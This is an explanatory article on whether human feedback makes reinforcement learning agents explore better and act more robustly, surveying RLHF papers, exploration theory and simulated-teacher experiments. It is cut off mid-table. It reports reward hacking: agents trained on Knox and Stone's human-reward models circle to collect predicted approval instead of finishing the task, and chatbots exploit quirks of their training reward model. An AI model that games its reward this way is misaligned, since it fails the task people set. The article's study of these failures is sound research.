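# Does human feedback make reinforcement learning agents explore better and act more robustly?

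## The claim and the terms needed to test it

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a number that scores the result (the reward), and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward later. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people judge what the agent does, and a second program uses their judgements to learn what to reward. Researchers first applied RLHF to video games and simulated robots, and it later became a standard step in training chatbots.

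A common claim about RLHF is that human feedback also makes agents more robust and better at exploring. One widely read encyclopedia entry presents this as settled, stating that the method has "been shown to improve" agents' robustness and exploration. The entry cites a single paper, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), which describes how the AI company Anthropic trained a language model to be a useful and inoffensive chatbot.

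### What the cited paper tested

Crowdworkers held written conversations with Anthropic's models and, at each turn, picked the more helpful of two candidate replies. In a separate task, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful reply. The researchers used these choices to train a reward model, a function that predicts how people would score a reply. They then used reinforcement learning to train the chatbot to give replies with high predicted scores.

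The reward model is the weak point of this arrangement because it copies human judgement imperfectly. If it scores some kind of reply too highly, training will tend to produce more replies like it. To measure the problem, Bai and colleagues split their roughly 140,000 comparisons in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. They trained the chatbot against one reward model and scored it with the other, held-out one. If the held-out model gives a lower score than the training model, the chatbot has probably picked up quirks of the training model instead of improving.

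They did this with chatbots of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), and with held-out reward models of the same seven sizes. The two scores agreed for about the first 150,000 training samples, after which the training reward model gave the higher score. Bai and colleagues concluded that RLHF becomes gradually less robust as scores rise, and that larger reward models are more robust than smaller ones. They added that the experiments were not conclusive, since the two reward models might fail in the same places. In a more direct check, crowdworkers compared versions of the chatbot from different stages of training and saw less improvement than the reward model had predicted, partly because their conversations differed from the prompts used to compute the prediction.

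This is careful work, but it answers a different question, which is how far one can trust a reward model inside RLHF. It finds that the reward model becomes less trustworthy as training goes on. Elsewhere the paper does compare chatbots trained with human feedback to versions without that training. Crowdworkers preferred the trained ones, and on standard language benchmarks the training tended to help large models and hurt small ones. Chatbots trained on both kinds of judgement also gave less harmful replies when crowdworkers tried to provoke them, whereas those trained for helpfulness alone were far easier to provoke. These comparisons show that a chatbot learns what people reward, but they do not test whether it copes better when conditions change. The paper's closest test of that is a small one on computer code. Models usually write worse code when the prompt contains buggy code, and Bai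 and colleagues found that feedback training did not improve their performance on such prompts. They also wrote that they had studied average behaviour and had not addressed worst-case robustness.

The paper contains no experiment on exploration, and its few relevant remarks lean against the claim. RLHF tends to lower a policy's entropy, which makes the chatbot's replies less varied, and the researchers worried that this would limit the variety of the data they could collect. They responded by having crowdworkers use several versions of the chatbot at once. They also trained without an entropy bonus, a common extra reward for keeping choices varied. In another experiment, retraining at roughly weekly intervals on fresh comparisons produced a chatbot that crowdworkers preferred over one that was not retrained this way, even when the number of comparisons was equal. This doesn't show that human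 feedback improves exploration, because both chatbots had learned from human feedback and differed in where their comparisons were drawn from.

The citation does not support the claim on either count. The claim may still be true, but the evidence has to come from elsewhere, mostly from games, simulated control and physical robots, where exploration is a harder problem than it is for a chatbot.

### Agents, rewards and the problem of exploration

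The standard formal picture, as Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, set it out, has a few parts. At each step the agent observes a state s (the position of its joints, say, or the current screen of a game) and chooses an action a. The environment then moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on s and a, and returns a reward R(s, a). A policy is the rule by which the agent chooses its action in each state. Over a whole attempt the agent collects a return:

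return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The agent tries to learn the policy with the highest expected return. RLHF keeps this setup, except that nobody has written down the reward function R. The algorithm alternates between fitting a reward model to people's answers and training the policy on the rewards that model predicts.

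Writing R by hand is hard, and the easiest version to write is often the hardest to learn from. An agent with a sparse reward is rewarded only when it completes the task, so it learns nothing from most attempts. Suppose a maze has twenty junctions in a row with two exits at each, a wrong turn ends the attempt, and the only reward is at the end. An agent that chooses at random will finish about once in a million attempts (2²⁰ is 1,048,576). Until it first finishes, the reward gives it no basis for preferring one turn to another.

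Exploration means trying actions or visiting states whose value the agent does not yet know, in order to find better behaviour. Exploitation means doing what already looks best. Every agent has to balance the two, and the simplest rule is to usually take the best-known action and occasionally take a random one. That rule is useless in the maze, because there is no best-known action. It also fails when a small early reward draws the agent away from a larger one further on.

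Engineers have two remedies that need no human feedback during training. One is to add intermediate rewards for signs of progress, though Kaufmann and colleagues pointed out that the agent may collect these rewards and never finish the task. The other is to give the agent a bonus for novelty, for instance for reaching states it has rarely visited. To support the claim, human guidance has to work better than these novelty bonuses.

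Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, noted that experts can use what they already know to guide an agent through a large space of states, or to free it when it has settled on a mediocre strategy. In the maze, if a person says "right" or "wrong" at each junction, the agent needs at most twenty corrections instead of a million attempts. This assumes that the person knows the way and never errs or tires, and that the agent remembers every answer. Experiments are needed to measure how much of the advantage remains when those assumptions fail.

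### Uncertainty about the world and about what people want

An agent can be uncertain about how the world works or about what people want. The household robot that Metz and colleagues used as a running example can illustrate both. The robot may not know whether carrying a wet mop across the carpet will leave a trail of water, but it can find out by trying. It may also not know whether its owner minds a wet carpet, and trying will teach it that only if somebody reacts.

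Researchers often estimate both kinds of uncertainty with ensemble disagreement, which means training several models separately and measuring the spread among their predictions. When the models predict the next state, a wide spread marks a part of the world that the agent has not learned yet, and when they predict human approval, it marks behaviour that someone should ask a person about. A method can do well at one and badly at the other, so a general claim that RLHF helps agents "handle uncertainty" is ambiguous unless the writer specifies which kind.

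The two also compete for the agent's time. Kaufmann and colleagues described a new version of the exploration-exploitation trade-off, in which the agent must choose between visiting states that may well be bad, because showing them to a person would improve the reward model, and staying with states it currently estimates to be good. An agent that explores to learn what people want may look worse at the task for a while.

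### Three meanings of robustness

"Robust" is an even more slippery word, and the literature on human feedback uses it for at least three properties.

A training process has *tolerance of wrong labels* if it still succeeds when some of the feedback is mistaken. Researchers can test this by corrupting a known share of the labels and checking whether the agent still learns. Human data normally contains mistakes and disagreements. Bai and colleagues reported that Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowdworkers on only about 63% of comparisons, yet the training still produced a chatbot that crowdworkers preferred. This is encouraging, but it isn't a test of tolerance because nobody trained a second chatbot on cleaner labels for comparison.

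*Policy robustness* is a trained agent's ability to keep performing when something disturbs it or conditions change. For example, a robot might keep its balance after a push, or pick up a cup heavier than the ones it trained on. Most readers probably have this meaning in mind when they hear that feedback makes agents robust. A difference between training conditions and the conditions of use is called *distribution shift*.

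*Reward-model robustness* means that the learned reward still tracks what people want when an agent optimises it hard. The split-data experiment at Anthropic measured this property.

A system can have one of these properties and lack another. A training process may tolerate a tenth of its labels being wrong and still produce a robot that falls over on a new floor, and a policy may be trained with an excellent reward model but in only one room. The distinction also clarifies an argument for RLHF from Kaufmann and colleagues, who wrote that learning from feedback fosters robust training because people can refine the reward function and adjust it to distribution shift as the agent learns. That is plausible for the reward model as long as people keep giving feedback, but it gives no particular reason to expect the finished policy to cope with a change that comes after they stop.

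### Forms of feedback, and where it enters

Human feedback here means any signal a person gives about an agent's behaviour during training. Most of the experiments use one of three forms:

- A *rating* scores a single piece of behaviour, with a number or just "good" or "bad".
- A *preference* states which of two pieces of behaviour is better. The pieces are usually short clips of the agent in action.
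- A *correction* shows or tells the agent what it should have done instead. When a person takes control for a while to do this, the correction is an intervention.

Metz and colleagues classed ratings and preferences as evaluative feedback and corrections as instructive. A rating is quick to give, but the person has to keep a consistent scale in mind, and what counts as "good" tends to drift as the agent improves. A preference needs no scale but carries little information, and Kaufmann and colleagues reported that, as a result, reward models trained on comparisons can attribute reward to the wrong feature of the behaviour. A correction carries much more information, but the person giving it must know at least partly how to do the task.

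Where the feedback enters training matters more for this claim than its form. Feedback can enter *as the reward*, so that people's judgements define the agent's goal, which is RLHF in the strict sense. It can *guide exploration* while the agent still pursues a reward that comes from the task itself. Or it can enter *as actions*, when a person steers the agent or tells it which move to make, and the agent learns from the result. A press of a "good" button can serve as a reward or guide exploration, depending on how the algorithm uses it.

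The effect of a human mistake depends on how the agent uses the feedback. If a person's judgements serve as the reward, a consistent misjudgement becomes part of the agent's goal. If the judgements only direct exploration, the agent wastes time in the wrong places, but the task's own reward can still correct it. If a person supplies a bad action, the agent may learn a bad habit, or it may drop the action once it finds something that earns more reward. A result from one of these arrangements may therefore not hold for another.

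In a demonstration, a person performs the task from start to finish and the agent learns from the recording. Metz and colleagues counted this as a kind of instructive feedback, but Kaufmann and colleagues treated it separately, with good reason. A demonstration requires someone who can already do the task, and that person is not reacting to anything the agent did. An agent that learns from demonstrations alone also struggles to outperform its teacher. Demonstrations solve much of the exploration problem in advance. In the maze, a single recording of the right route contains all twenty turns. If a robot starts with demonstrations and then receives corrections, its success may be due more to the demonstrations than to the corrections. Finding out requires an experiment that varies the two separately.

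### From comparisons to a reward

Since a preference is only a statement that one clip is better than another, something has to turn it into numbers. Nearly all the work on preferences uses the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952. Suppose the reward model assigns a reward to every step of each clip, and these add up to R₁ for one clip and R₂ for the other. The probability that a person prefers the clip with total R₁ is then

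P = 1 / (1 + e^(R₂ − R₁))

If the totals are 3 and 2, the formula gives 1 / (1 + e⁻¹), or about a 73% chance that the person picks the clip with the higher total. Only the difference matters, so totals of 103 and 102 also give 73%. Equal totals give 50%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Bai and colleagues used the same formula, with one score for each whole reply instead of a sum over steps.

Training adjusts the reward model to make the answers people gave as probable as possible under the formula. Suppose the person in the example picks the clip with the lower total. The formula predicts that this will happen 27% of the time, so the answer narrows the gap between the two totals but does not reverse the ranking on its own. The method therefore tolerates some wrong labels.

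That tolerance depends on the assumption that people err often when two clips are nearly equal and almost never when one is plainly better. When the clips' totals differ by 5, the formula gives less than a 1% chance of a wrong answer. A bored person who hits the wrong key one time in twenty breaks this assumption, and studies of people as teachers have found other departures from it. Even a careful teacher's answer concerns only the totals, so it does not show which step of the clip earned the approval. The reward model has to work that out from many comparisons.

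### What a fair test needs

To test whether feedback improves an agent, researchers must compare it with an agent that has the same learning algorithm, network and task but no feedback. This is difficult when people's judgements are the only reward, because an agent without them has nothing to learn from. Researchers therefore choose tasks with a known score, hide it from the agent that learns from people, and give it to the other agent as its reward. The result then depends on how good the score is. Beating an agent trained on a sparse score shows that people supplied something useful, but a better-designed reward might have supplied it too. For exploration, the comparison should also include an agent with an automatic novelty bonus, because random exploration is easy to beat in a task such as a twenty-junction maze.

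Both agents also need the same number of steps in the environment, including steps used to make clips for people to judge and steps during which a person was in control. A test of policy robustness should subject both trained agents to the same disturbance and report how well each performed before and after it. An agent that performed better beforehand may still be ahead afterward, even if its performance fell by as much as the other's or more.

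A fair account of human effort lists the number of answers people gave, the minutes they took and any demonstrations that came first. Kaufmann and colleagues stressed that answers from people are expensive, and suggested that the difficulty of collecting them may explain why so many studies use a simulated teacher, a program that answers in a person's place by consulting a known reward function. Such a program can give ten thousand answers overnight, which makes it easy to forget that a person would have needed days. The benefit of an hour of human corrections should also be compared with what an engineer could have gained by spending that hour improving the reward function.

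## What mathematical theory proves about feedback and exploration

The twenty-junction maze is easier to analyse as a corridor with twenty doors in a row. Each door has one button that opens it and another that ends the attempt, which is called an episode. As in the maze, the only reward is at the end, and pressing buttons at random takes about 1.05 million episodes on average to reach it.

Now suppose a person points out the right button each time the agent presses the wrong one. The agent makes at most one mistake per door, so it finishes by its 21st episode. This 50,000-fold gain doesn't require the person, because an agent that remembers its failures also needs at most 21 episodes. Pressing the wrong button ends the episode, and there are only two buttons, so the agent can already infer which one is right.

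A person's feedback becomes useful when the building is larger. Suppose each door also has 1,000 empty side rooms that the agent can enter and leave freely. An agent with a novelty bonus may visit all 20,000, because each is new and the task's reward doesn't mark any of them as pointless. A person who knows the building can rule them out, but this may take 20,000 remarks if the agent applies each "not in there" to a single room. Pointing out the right buttons takes only twenty remarks. The gain from feedback therefore depends on the agent used for comparison. It is enormous compared with random pressing, but when there are no side rooms, it is zero compared with an agent that has a memory. Compared with a novelty-seeking agent, it grows with the amount of irrelevant space.

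People also make mistakes. If the person names a button at each door and is wrong 10% of the time, all twenty answers are right with probability 0.9²⁰, or about 0.12. Asking three times per door and taking the majority raises this to about 0.57 but takes 60 answers instead of 20. Asking five times raises it to about 0.84 and takes 100 answers. These figures assume that the errors are independent, but a person who misremembers door 7 will probably give the same wrong answer all five times.

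The harm from a wrong answer also depends on whether the agent still watches what happens. If it follows single answers and ignores everything else, it has an 88% chance of never finishing. If it treats the answers as first guesses and switches buttons after a failure, each wrong answer adds one episode. On average, two of the twenty answers are wrong, so the agent finishes in about three episodes.

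### Critics and starting values

Some standard algorithms search as badly as the random agent. Q-learning, one of the oldest, estimates the future reward for each action in each state, called a Q-value, and usually picks the action with the highest one. If every Q-value starts at zero and failures earn zero reward, a failure leaves the Q-values unchanged, so the agent keeps choosing actions at random.

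Whitehead (1991) calculated how long an agent takes to first reach a goal by moving at random in an idealised class of tasks. The agent moves step by step towards or away from the goal, can undo any move, and earns a reward only on arrival. If a random move is more likely to lead away from the goal than towards it, the expected search time grows exponentially with the size of the task. When 55% of the moves that change the distance to the goal lead away from it, each extra step of depth multiplies the time by about 1.22, so fifty extra steps multiply it by more than 20,000.

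Whitehead then added an external critic who sometimes tells the agent whether its last action was the best one. The agent stores these verdicts separately from the task's reward, as a bias on its choices that fades unless the critic repeats it. With the critic, the bound on search time grows linearly with the number of states and is inversely proportional to how often the critic comments, so even rare comments avoid the exponential growth. Each verdict arrives after the agent has already moved, but if the agent can undo a bad move, or start again when the critic objects, the expected search time depends on the length of the best route, not on the number of states.

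Koenig and Simmons (1993), in *Complexity Analysis of Real-Time Reinforcement Learning*, objected that the exponential result came from the way researchers had set up the agent. The journal version of their analysis, *The Effect of Representation and Knowledge on Goal-Directed Exploration with Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms* (1996), gives two simple fixes. One is to give the agent a small penalty for every action, so that actions it has tried look worse than those it hasn't. The other is to change the starting Q-values. In the corridor, if every button starts at the value of the final reward, a wrong press lowers that button's value below the other's, so the agent remembers its failures without needing a critic.

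Their proofs concern worlds without chance events, but the idea also applies to worlds with random transitions. According to *Reinforcement learning sample complexity analysis*, a running list of theorems in this area, Kearns and Singh proved in 1998 that efficient exploration is possible in such worlds. Brafman and Tennenholtz later got the same result with an agent that maximises observed reward plus uncertainty.

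In these results, an agent that explores well without help needs time that grows polynomially with the size of the world, including its side rooms, for instance with the square or cube of that size. A reliable critic can reduce this to time that grows only with the length of the route. The proof makes the strong assumption that the critic is never wrong.

### Turning preferences into rewards

Whitehead's critic judges single actions, whereas most RLHF uses comparisons between clips. In *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, Wang, Liu and Jin (2023) proved that learning from comparisons is no harder than learning from rewards for a wide class of problems. They did this by showing how to convert a person's comparisons into rewards that an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can use.

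The converter starts with a set of candidate reward functions and one reference trajectory, which is a recording of an episode under a random policy. Whenever the learning algorithm asks how much reward a new trajectory deserves, the converter proceeds as follows:

1. It checks how far the remaining candidates disagree about the gap in reward between the new trajectory and the reference.
2. If they nearly agree, it returns that gap as the reward, and nobody has to answer anything.
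3. If they disagree, it asks the person to compare the two trajectories many times, and turns the share of wins into a gap. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a 73% share means a gap of 1.
4. It discards the candidates that do not fit the answers so far.

The learned rewards are all off by the same constant, which does no harm, and they also contain small errors. Wang and colleagues showed that many standard learning algorithms tolerate these errors or can be modified to tolerate them. With such an algorithm, the agent needs as many episodes as it would with the true reward. The number of questions depends on how complicated the reward function may be, not on how many episodes the agent runs.

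For a task with S states, A actions and H steps per episode, and an acceptable shortfall of ε in the final policy, the two quantities grow as

episodes: H³SA / ε²  questions: H²S²A² / (α²ε²)

leaving out constants and logarithms. Here α is the smallest slope of the curve that turns a reward gap into a probability of preference. Such bounds cover the worst task of a given size, so they say little about the actual number for any one task. With twenty doors and ε = 0.1, the first formula gives 32 million episodes, more than the random agent needs. Their use is in showing how the cost grows. Doubling the corridor to forty doors multiplies both formulas by 16, but multiplies the random agent's average by about a million.

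The guarantee depends on the strong assumptions that the true reward is among the candidates and that the person's answers follow a known curve that is nowhere flat. Wang and colleagues proved that if the curve is unknown or step-shaped, the agent may be unable to identify the best policy no matter how many answers it collects.

The step-shaped case is surprising because it describes a perfect teacher, one who always picks the better clip. Suppose one policy always produces a decent result, and another produces an excellent or a terrible one with equal chance. The perfect teacher's answers show only that excellent beats decent and decent beats terrible. Which policy is better on average depends on the sizes of those two gaps. The method can estimate those sizes only from how often the teacher picks the worse clip, so it needs a teacher who makes mistakes at the rates the formula predicts.

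A nearly flat curve is almost as bad as a flat one. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the slope shrinks exponentially as the gap widens, and at a gap of 20 it is about two billionths. Since the number of questions grows with 1/α², the bound becomes too large to be useful for tasks in which clips can differ that much.

This theorem shows that an agent learning from preferences needs no more episodes than the same agent learning from the reward behind those preferences. It does not show that feedback improves exploration. Anyone who has the reward can work out the preferences from it, so preferences can't give the agent an advantage over the reward. Wang and colleagues state explicitly that the ordinary learning algorithm does the exploring. The converter will not correct the problem if that algorithm explores badly.

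In the corridor, a teacher who compares whole episodes by the official reward has no basis for choosing between two failures, because both earned zero. Preferring the episode that got further down the corridor helps a great deal, but only by applying a different and more informative reward. Any advantage in exploration therefore comes from what the teacher knows about the task beyond the official reward, and a theorem that assumes the teacher's answers follow from that reward excludes this knowledge.

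### Optimism and pessimism

Theorists usually measure exploration by regret, the total reward an agent loses while learning compared with acting optimally from the start. An agent that never improves has regret proportional to the number of episodes T. A typical good result is regret proportional to √T, so the average loss per episode halves each time the number of episodes quadruples.

Most such results use optimism, in which the agent adds a bonus for uncertainty to each estimate and chooses the action with the highest total. Suppose an agent estimates that action A is worth 5, give or take 1, and action B is worth 4, give or take 3. With the bonus, A scores 6 and B scores 7, so the agent tries B. Either B turns out to be good, or the agent learns that it is not and stops trying it. In practice, the bonus is often based on how much the estimates of an ensemble of models disagree.

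A pessimistic agent subtracts the same margin, scores the two actions 4 and 1, and picks A. This suits training on a fixed set of answers, where no new answers will arrive to correct the estimate for B if it is wrong. Pessimism protects against the overestimates that Bai and colleagues measured in their reward models, but it does not help an agent discover anything. The range of behaviour in the fixed data limits what the agent can learn.

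Pacchiano, Saha and Lee (2021), in *Dueling RL*, gave some of the first regret bounds for reinforcement learning from preferences. In each round the agent runs two policies and receives a single bit saying which trajectory was better. Both policies count towards the regret, so the agent can't set one aside for wild experiments at no cost. The teacher scores a trajectory by a weighted sum of d known features, with unknown weights, and answers according to the Bradley–Terry formula. When the agent already knows how the world works, regret grows as

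S · H · d · log(T/δ) · √T

where δ is the probability that the guarantee fails. When the agent must also learn how the world works, other terms appear but the growth with √T remains.

*UBP2* (2026) separates the two kinds of uncertainty more plainly, adding one bonus for uncertainty about how the world will respond and another for uncertainty about the reward. The agent's loss in any episode is then at most a weighted sum of those two uncertainties for the policy it chose. So if the agent loses a lot, it must have gone somewhere it knew little about, and going there will usually teach it more.

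Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, showed that optimism can go wrong in three recent algorithms for language models when feedback comes as comparisons. In a simple example, there are three possible replies, one good and two bad. One of the algorithms measures uncertainty relative to the good reply, which it has not sampled yet. Both bad replies therefore look uncertain, so the algorithm samples them and has a person compare them with each other. That comparison doesn't show how either compares with the good reply, so both still look uncertain and the algorithm keeps sampling them. Li and Yan proved that, with a probability of at least 16%, the algorithm stays stuck for a number of rounds that grows exponentially with r/β, where r is the largest possible reward and β is the strength of a penalty for straying from the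 original model. If r/β is 20, that is more than 200 million rounds.

The other two algorithms, in effect, compare each new reply with one from the original model. This fails in a different way if the original model is poor, because the new reply nearly always wins and the comparison provides little information. Li and Yan instead compare a reply from the current policy with one from the previous policy, so the baseline improves along with the agent. The regret then grows as T^((β+1)/(β+2)). Developers have reported using β values of around 0.01 to 0.02, which put the exponent barely above one half, so the growth is close to the usual √T.

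Two papers from 2026 continue this work. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* attaches the exploration bonus to the estimated difference between two replies. *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences* derives a bound for greedy sampling, in which the agent adds no exploration bonus. The bound grows with the square of the logarithm of T, far slower than √T. It applies when the objective penalizes extreme policies and the features are diverse enough. Under those conditions, deliberate exploration may be unnecessary.

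Li and Yan's theorem applies to bandits, problems in which the agent makes one choice, sees the result and starts afresh. *Data-dependent Exploration* likewise treats a whole reply to a prompt as a single choice. In a bandit, every option is available from the first round, but the corridor is hard because the agent can't reach door 20 until it has passed the other nineteen. Treating each complete sequence of button presses as one option would make the corridor a bandit, but it would have 1,048,576 options, and Li and Yan's bound grows with the square of the number of options. The results of Wang and colleagues, Pacchiano and colleagues and *UBP2* do cover sequences of decisions, but their bounds measure the distance from perfect play and don't compare the agent with one that explored without human feedback.

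### Advice from experts

Theorems about advice come closer to such a comparison. *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Policy Advice* (Azar, Lazaric and Brunskill, 2013) studies an agent that receives a set of complete policies, possibly from several advisers, and must find out which works best. The algorithm applies optimism to the choice of policy instead of the choice of action. It runs the policy with the highest plausible average reward for a while, updates its estimate, and drops a policy that performs much worse than predicted. Regret relative to the best policy in the set grows with √T and does not depend on the number of states or actions. If five people each give the agent a route through the corridor and one route is right, the agent needs at most five episodes to find it, however many side rooms there are.

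The algorithm guarantees performance only as good as the best adviser's. If that adviser's policy earns 0.9 per step and the optimal policy earns 1.0, the agent keeps falling short by 0.1 per step, or 100,000 over a million steps. The algorithm does not explore beyond the advice, which it would have to do to perform better.

Jarne Ornia, Dyer and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Decision Making observing an Expert*, put a number on how much an expert's example is worth. Their agent sees the outcomes that an expert obtained, but not the actions that led to them, and rules out versions of the world in which the best action would not have produced those outcomes. The bound on its expected regret is

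C · √(T · (H₀ − I))

where C is a constant that depends on the problem, H₀ is the agent's initial uncertainty about which action is best, and I is the amount by which the expert's data reduce it. With sixteen equally likely actions the uncertainty is 4 bits. If the data narrow them down to two, 1 bit remains, and the bound falls by half. Data that are informative about the world but not about the best action leave the bound where it was. This theorem, too, covers only bandits.

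Real advisers err, and Seraj, Meng and Sylvain (2025), in *Contextual bandits with entropy-based human feedback*, included this in their analysis. Their agent asks for advice only when it is undecided, meaning that its policy spreads its choices over many actions. The regret bound has one term for the rounds in which it decides alone, which shrinks as it asks more often, and another for the rounds with advice, which vanishes if the adviser is always right. For a fallible adviser the second term is

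pT(1 − q) / (1 − q + log T)

where p is the share of rounds with a question and q is the adviser's accuracy. With p and q fixed, this grows almost in proportion to T, so bad advice eventually costs more than the agent's own exploration. Even that looks too favourable. The algorithm always follows the recommended action, so an adviser who is wrong at a fixed rate should cost the agent a fixed amount per question, without the division by log T, and Seraj and colleagues give little argument for that term. Their result is again for bandits, and in their experiments a program with access to the correct labels played the adviser.

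### Adding a signal without changing the goal

A person can also guide exploration by adding rewards for progress, though the agent may then collect these and never finish the task. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of extra reward that avoids this. It starts from a potential Φ, which is any function that gives each state a number, and pays the agent

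F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

for moving from state s to state s′, where γ is the discount factor. Adding F leaves the best policy unchanged. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of addition, apart from rescaling the whole reward, can change the best policy in some task. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) later characterised all the changes to a reward that preserve the best policies in a given task.

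In the corridor, let Φ be the number of doors the agent has passed, set it to 0 whenever the episode ends, and ignore discounting. Each correct button now earns an extra reward of 1 immediately. A wrong button at door 15 takes away the 14 the agent has collected, and finishing the corridor cancels the extra reward in the same way. The extra rewards sum to zero over every episode, so only the original reward distinguishes one complete episode from another, yet the agent gets useful information at every door. They also cancel around any loop, so the agent gains nothing by walking in and out of a side room.

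A person who supplies a badly chosen potential cannot change the best policy but can make the agent take far longer to find it. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) proved that an agent given the extra rewards from a potential Φ learns exactly like an agent without them whose Q-values start higher by Φ. Choosing a potential is therefore a way of choosing starting values, which can speed up the search or slow it severely. Values that are too low can make search times exponential again, while optimistic values keep them polynomial in a world without chance events.

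Raw human ratings don't have this protection, because nothing forces them to cancel around a loop. If a trainer presses "good" when the agent leaves a side room and nothing when it enters, the agent gets a reward of 1 each time it goes in and out. Knox and Stone found this problem in practice in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*. In data from two earlier experiments, 45 of 46 trainers had given more positive than negative reward in total. Knox and Stone trained new agents on reward models learned from 19 of these trainers, on a task in which a simulated car must rock back and forth to climb a hill. When the agents valued future reward as highly as immediate reward, all 19 models led to the worst possible performance. All five agents that Knox and Stone watched moved in circles, collecting predicted approval instead of finishing the task. With a discount factor of 0.99, agents trained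 on 18 of the 19 models still failed.

The original trainers had been teaching an agent that considered only immediate reward, and they might have rated a far-sighted one differently, but the mechanism does not depend on this. Reaching the goal ends the episode and the praise, so any loop with a positive total rating can be worth more than reaching the goal. In a follow-up, *Framing reinforcement learning from human reward* (2015), Knox and Stone found that mostly positive ratings can cause problems even in tasks that never end, when the agent updates its estimates mainly for nearby states. One way to avoid these problems is to keep the ratings separate from the task's reward and use them only to influence where the agent explores, as Whitehead's fading bias did.

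### What the theorems assume about the teacher

Nearly all of these guarantees hold for a teacher who does not change and who errs at random according to a formula the agent knows. Wang and colleagues acknowledged that people in experiments have preferred A to B, B to C and C to A, which no reward function can reproduce. For such teachers, their agent instead looks for a policy, possibly one that chooses at random, that no other policy beats more than half the time. They showed that existing methods for two-player games can find it. *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (2026) derives bounds for several imperfect teachers. Neither result covers a person who gets tired or whose standards rise as the agent improves.

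The theorems on preferences also limit what a person can comment on. Wang and colleagues allow comparisons only between trajectories the agent has produced, since people may be unable to judge artificial ones. In the corridor, half of a random agent's episodes end at the first door, and only one in 2,048 reaches door 12. A person can lead the agent forward one door at a time by preferring the longer of two episodes, but the agent must reach each new door before anyone can judge what it does there. Someone who knows the building could tell the agent in advance which button to press at door 12, but that would be an instruction rather than a preference.

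## Experiments with simulated teachers

Most experiments on learning from preferences use a simulated teacher instead of a person. The teacher is a program that compares two clips by adding up the true reward in each and picking the one with the higher total. The agent receives only these choices.

Researchers use simulated teachers mainly because collecting answers from people takes so long. In *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences*, Merk, Geles and colleagues (2025) had one person compare clips of a simulated drone. Collecting 1,000 usable answers took 4 hours and 43 minutes, including the time the agent spent training, or about 16 seconds per comparison. Some experiments with simulated teachers use 20,000 answers per run, which would take a person almost 90 hours at that pace. Researchers also repeat each run several times, because results vary with the random starting point. A program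 can supply all these answers quickly, and it applies the same standard to every algorithm. Because researchers know the true reward, they can also score the finished agent exactly.

This design can show how well an algorithm uses information that is correct, or wrong in a known way, but not that people would supply such information. The program reads exact positions and speeds from the simulator, whereas a person watches a video. The program also judges by a reward that an engineer wrote, and people may judge differently. In the drone experiment, the person and the engineered reward agreed on only 60.7% of the pairs that the person didn't call a tie.

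Simulated teachers also make results on exploration harder to interpret, because the reward behind their answers is usually dense, meaning it rises with every bit of progress, such as when a robot's hand gets closer to a door handle. The program's preferences reflect this guidance from the engineer who wrote the reward, so the engineer would deserve much of the credit if the agent beat one trained with a sparse reward. Since the preferences contain no more information than the reward behind them, researchers usually treat the score of an agent trained directly on that reward as the one to match.

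### Teachers with built-in flaws

Early experiments used a teacher that was never wrong. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, built a set of flawed ones, so that researchers could compare algorithms under more realistic conditions. Their teacher prefers the first of two clips with probability

P = 1 / (1 + e^(β(R₂ − R₁)))

This is the Bradley–Terry formula with two additions. The number β sets how reliable the teacher is. If the first clip is better by 1, the teacher picks it 50% of the time when β is 0, 73% when β is 1 and over 99% when β is 5. As β grows without limit, the teacher stops making errors. The other addition is a weight on each step of the clip, counted back from the end:

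R = r(last step) + γ · r(one step earlier) + γ² · r(two steps earlier) + …

Every step counts equally when γ is 1, but when γ is 0.9, the last seven steps of a 50-step clip carry more than half the weight, as if the teacher had partly forgotten the beginning.

Lee and colleagues compared a perfect teacher with five others that each had a single departure from it:

- The *random* teacher uses β = 1, so it errs mostly on close comparisons.
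- The *mistaken* teacher gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, however obvious the right one is.
- The *short-sighted* teacher uses γ = 0.9.
- The *skipping* teacher declines to answer if both clips are poor, meaning that each earns less than a tenth of what the current agent earns on average in that time.
- The *tying* teacher calls two clips equal if their totals differ by less than that same amount.

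Lee and colleagues tested two standard algorithms on two walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks, with ten runs of each. PEBBLE keeps its old experience and recalculates its rewards whenever the reward model changes, while PrefPPO learns only from recent experience. Both learned fairly well when the answers were correct, even if the teacher skipped questions or declared ties. On a four-legged walker, skips and ties worked better than forced choices. Both algorithms often did badly with the random and mistaken teachers. A common remedy, training the reward model as if each answer were only 95% certain, barely helped.

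This pattern is surprising because Wang and colleagues had proved that a perfect teacher can make the best policy impossible to identify. Only errors at predictable rates reveal how much better one option is than another. Yet in B-Pref the perfect teacher worked well, and the random teacher hurt performance even though its errors follow the formula that the reward model assumes. This is probably because the proof concerns choices between a safe result and a gamble. Those choices rarely arise when a simulated body responds predictably to its motors, so an error mostly just wastes an answer.

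Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much PEBBLE loses as errors become more common. They flipped a fixed share of the answers at random and trained agents to move three simulated bodies. Scores can range from 0 to 1,000, and each figure is an average of five runs:

| Share of wrong answers | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
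|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker (two legs, walking) | 864 | 563 | 535 | 127 |
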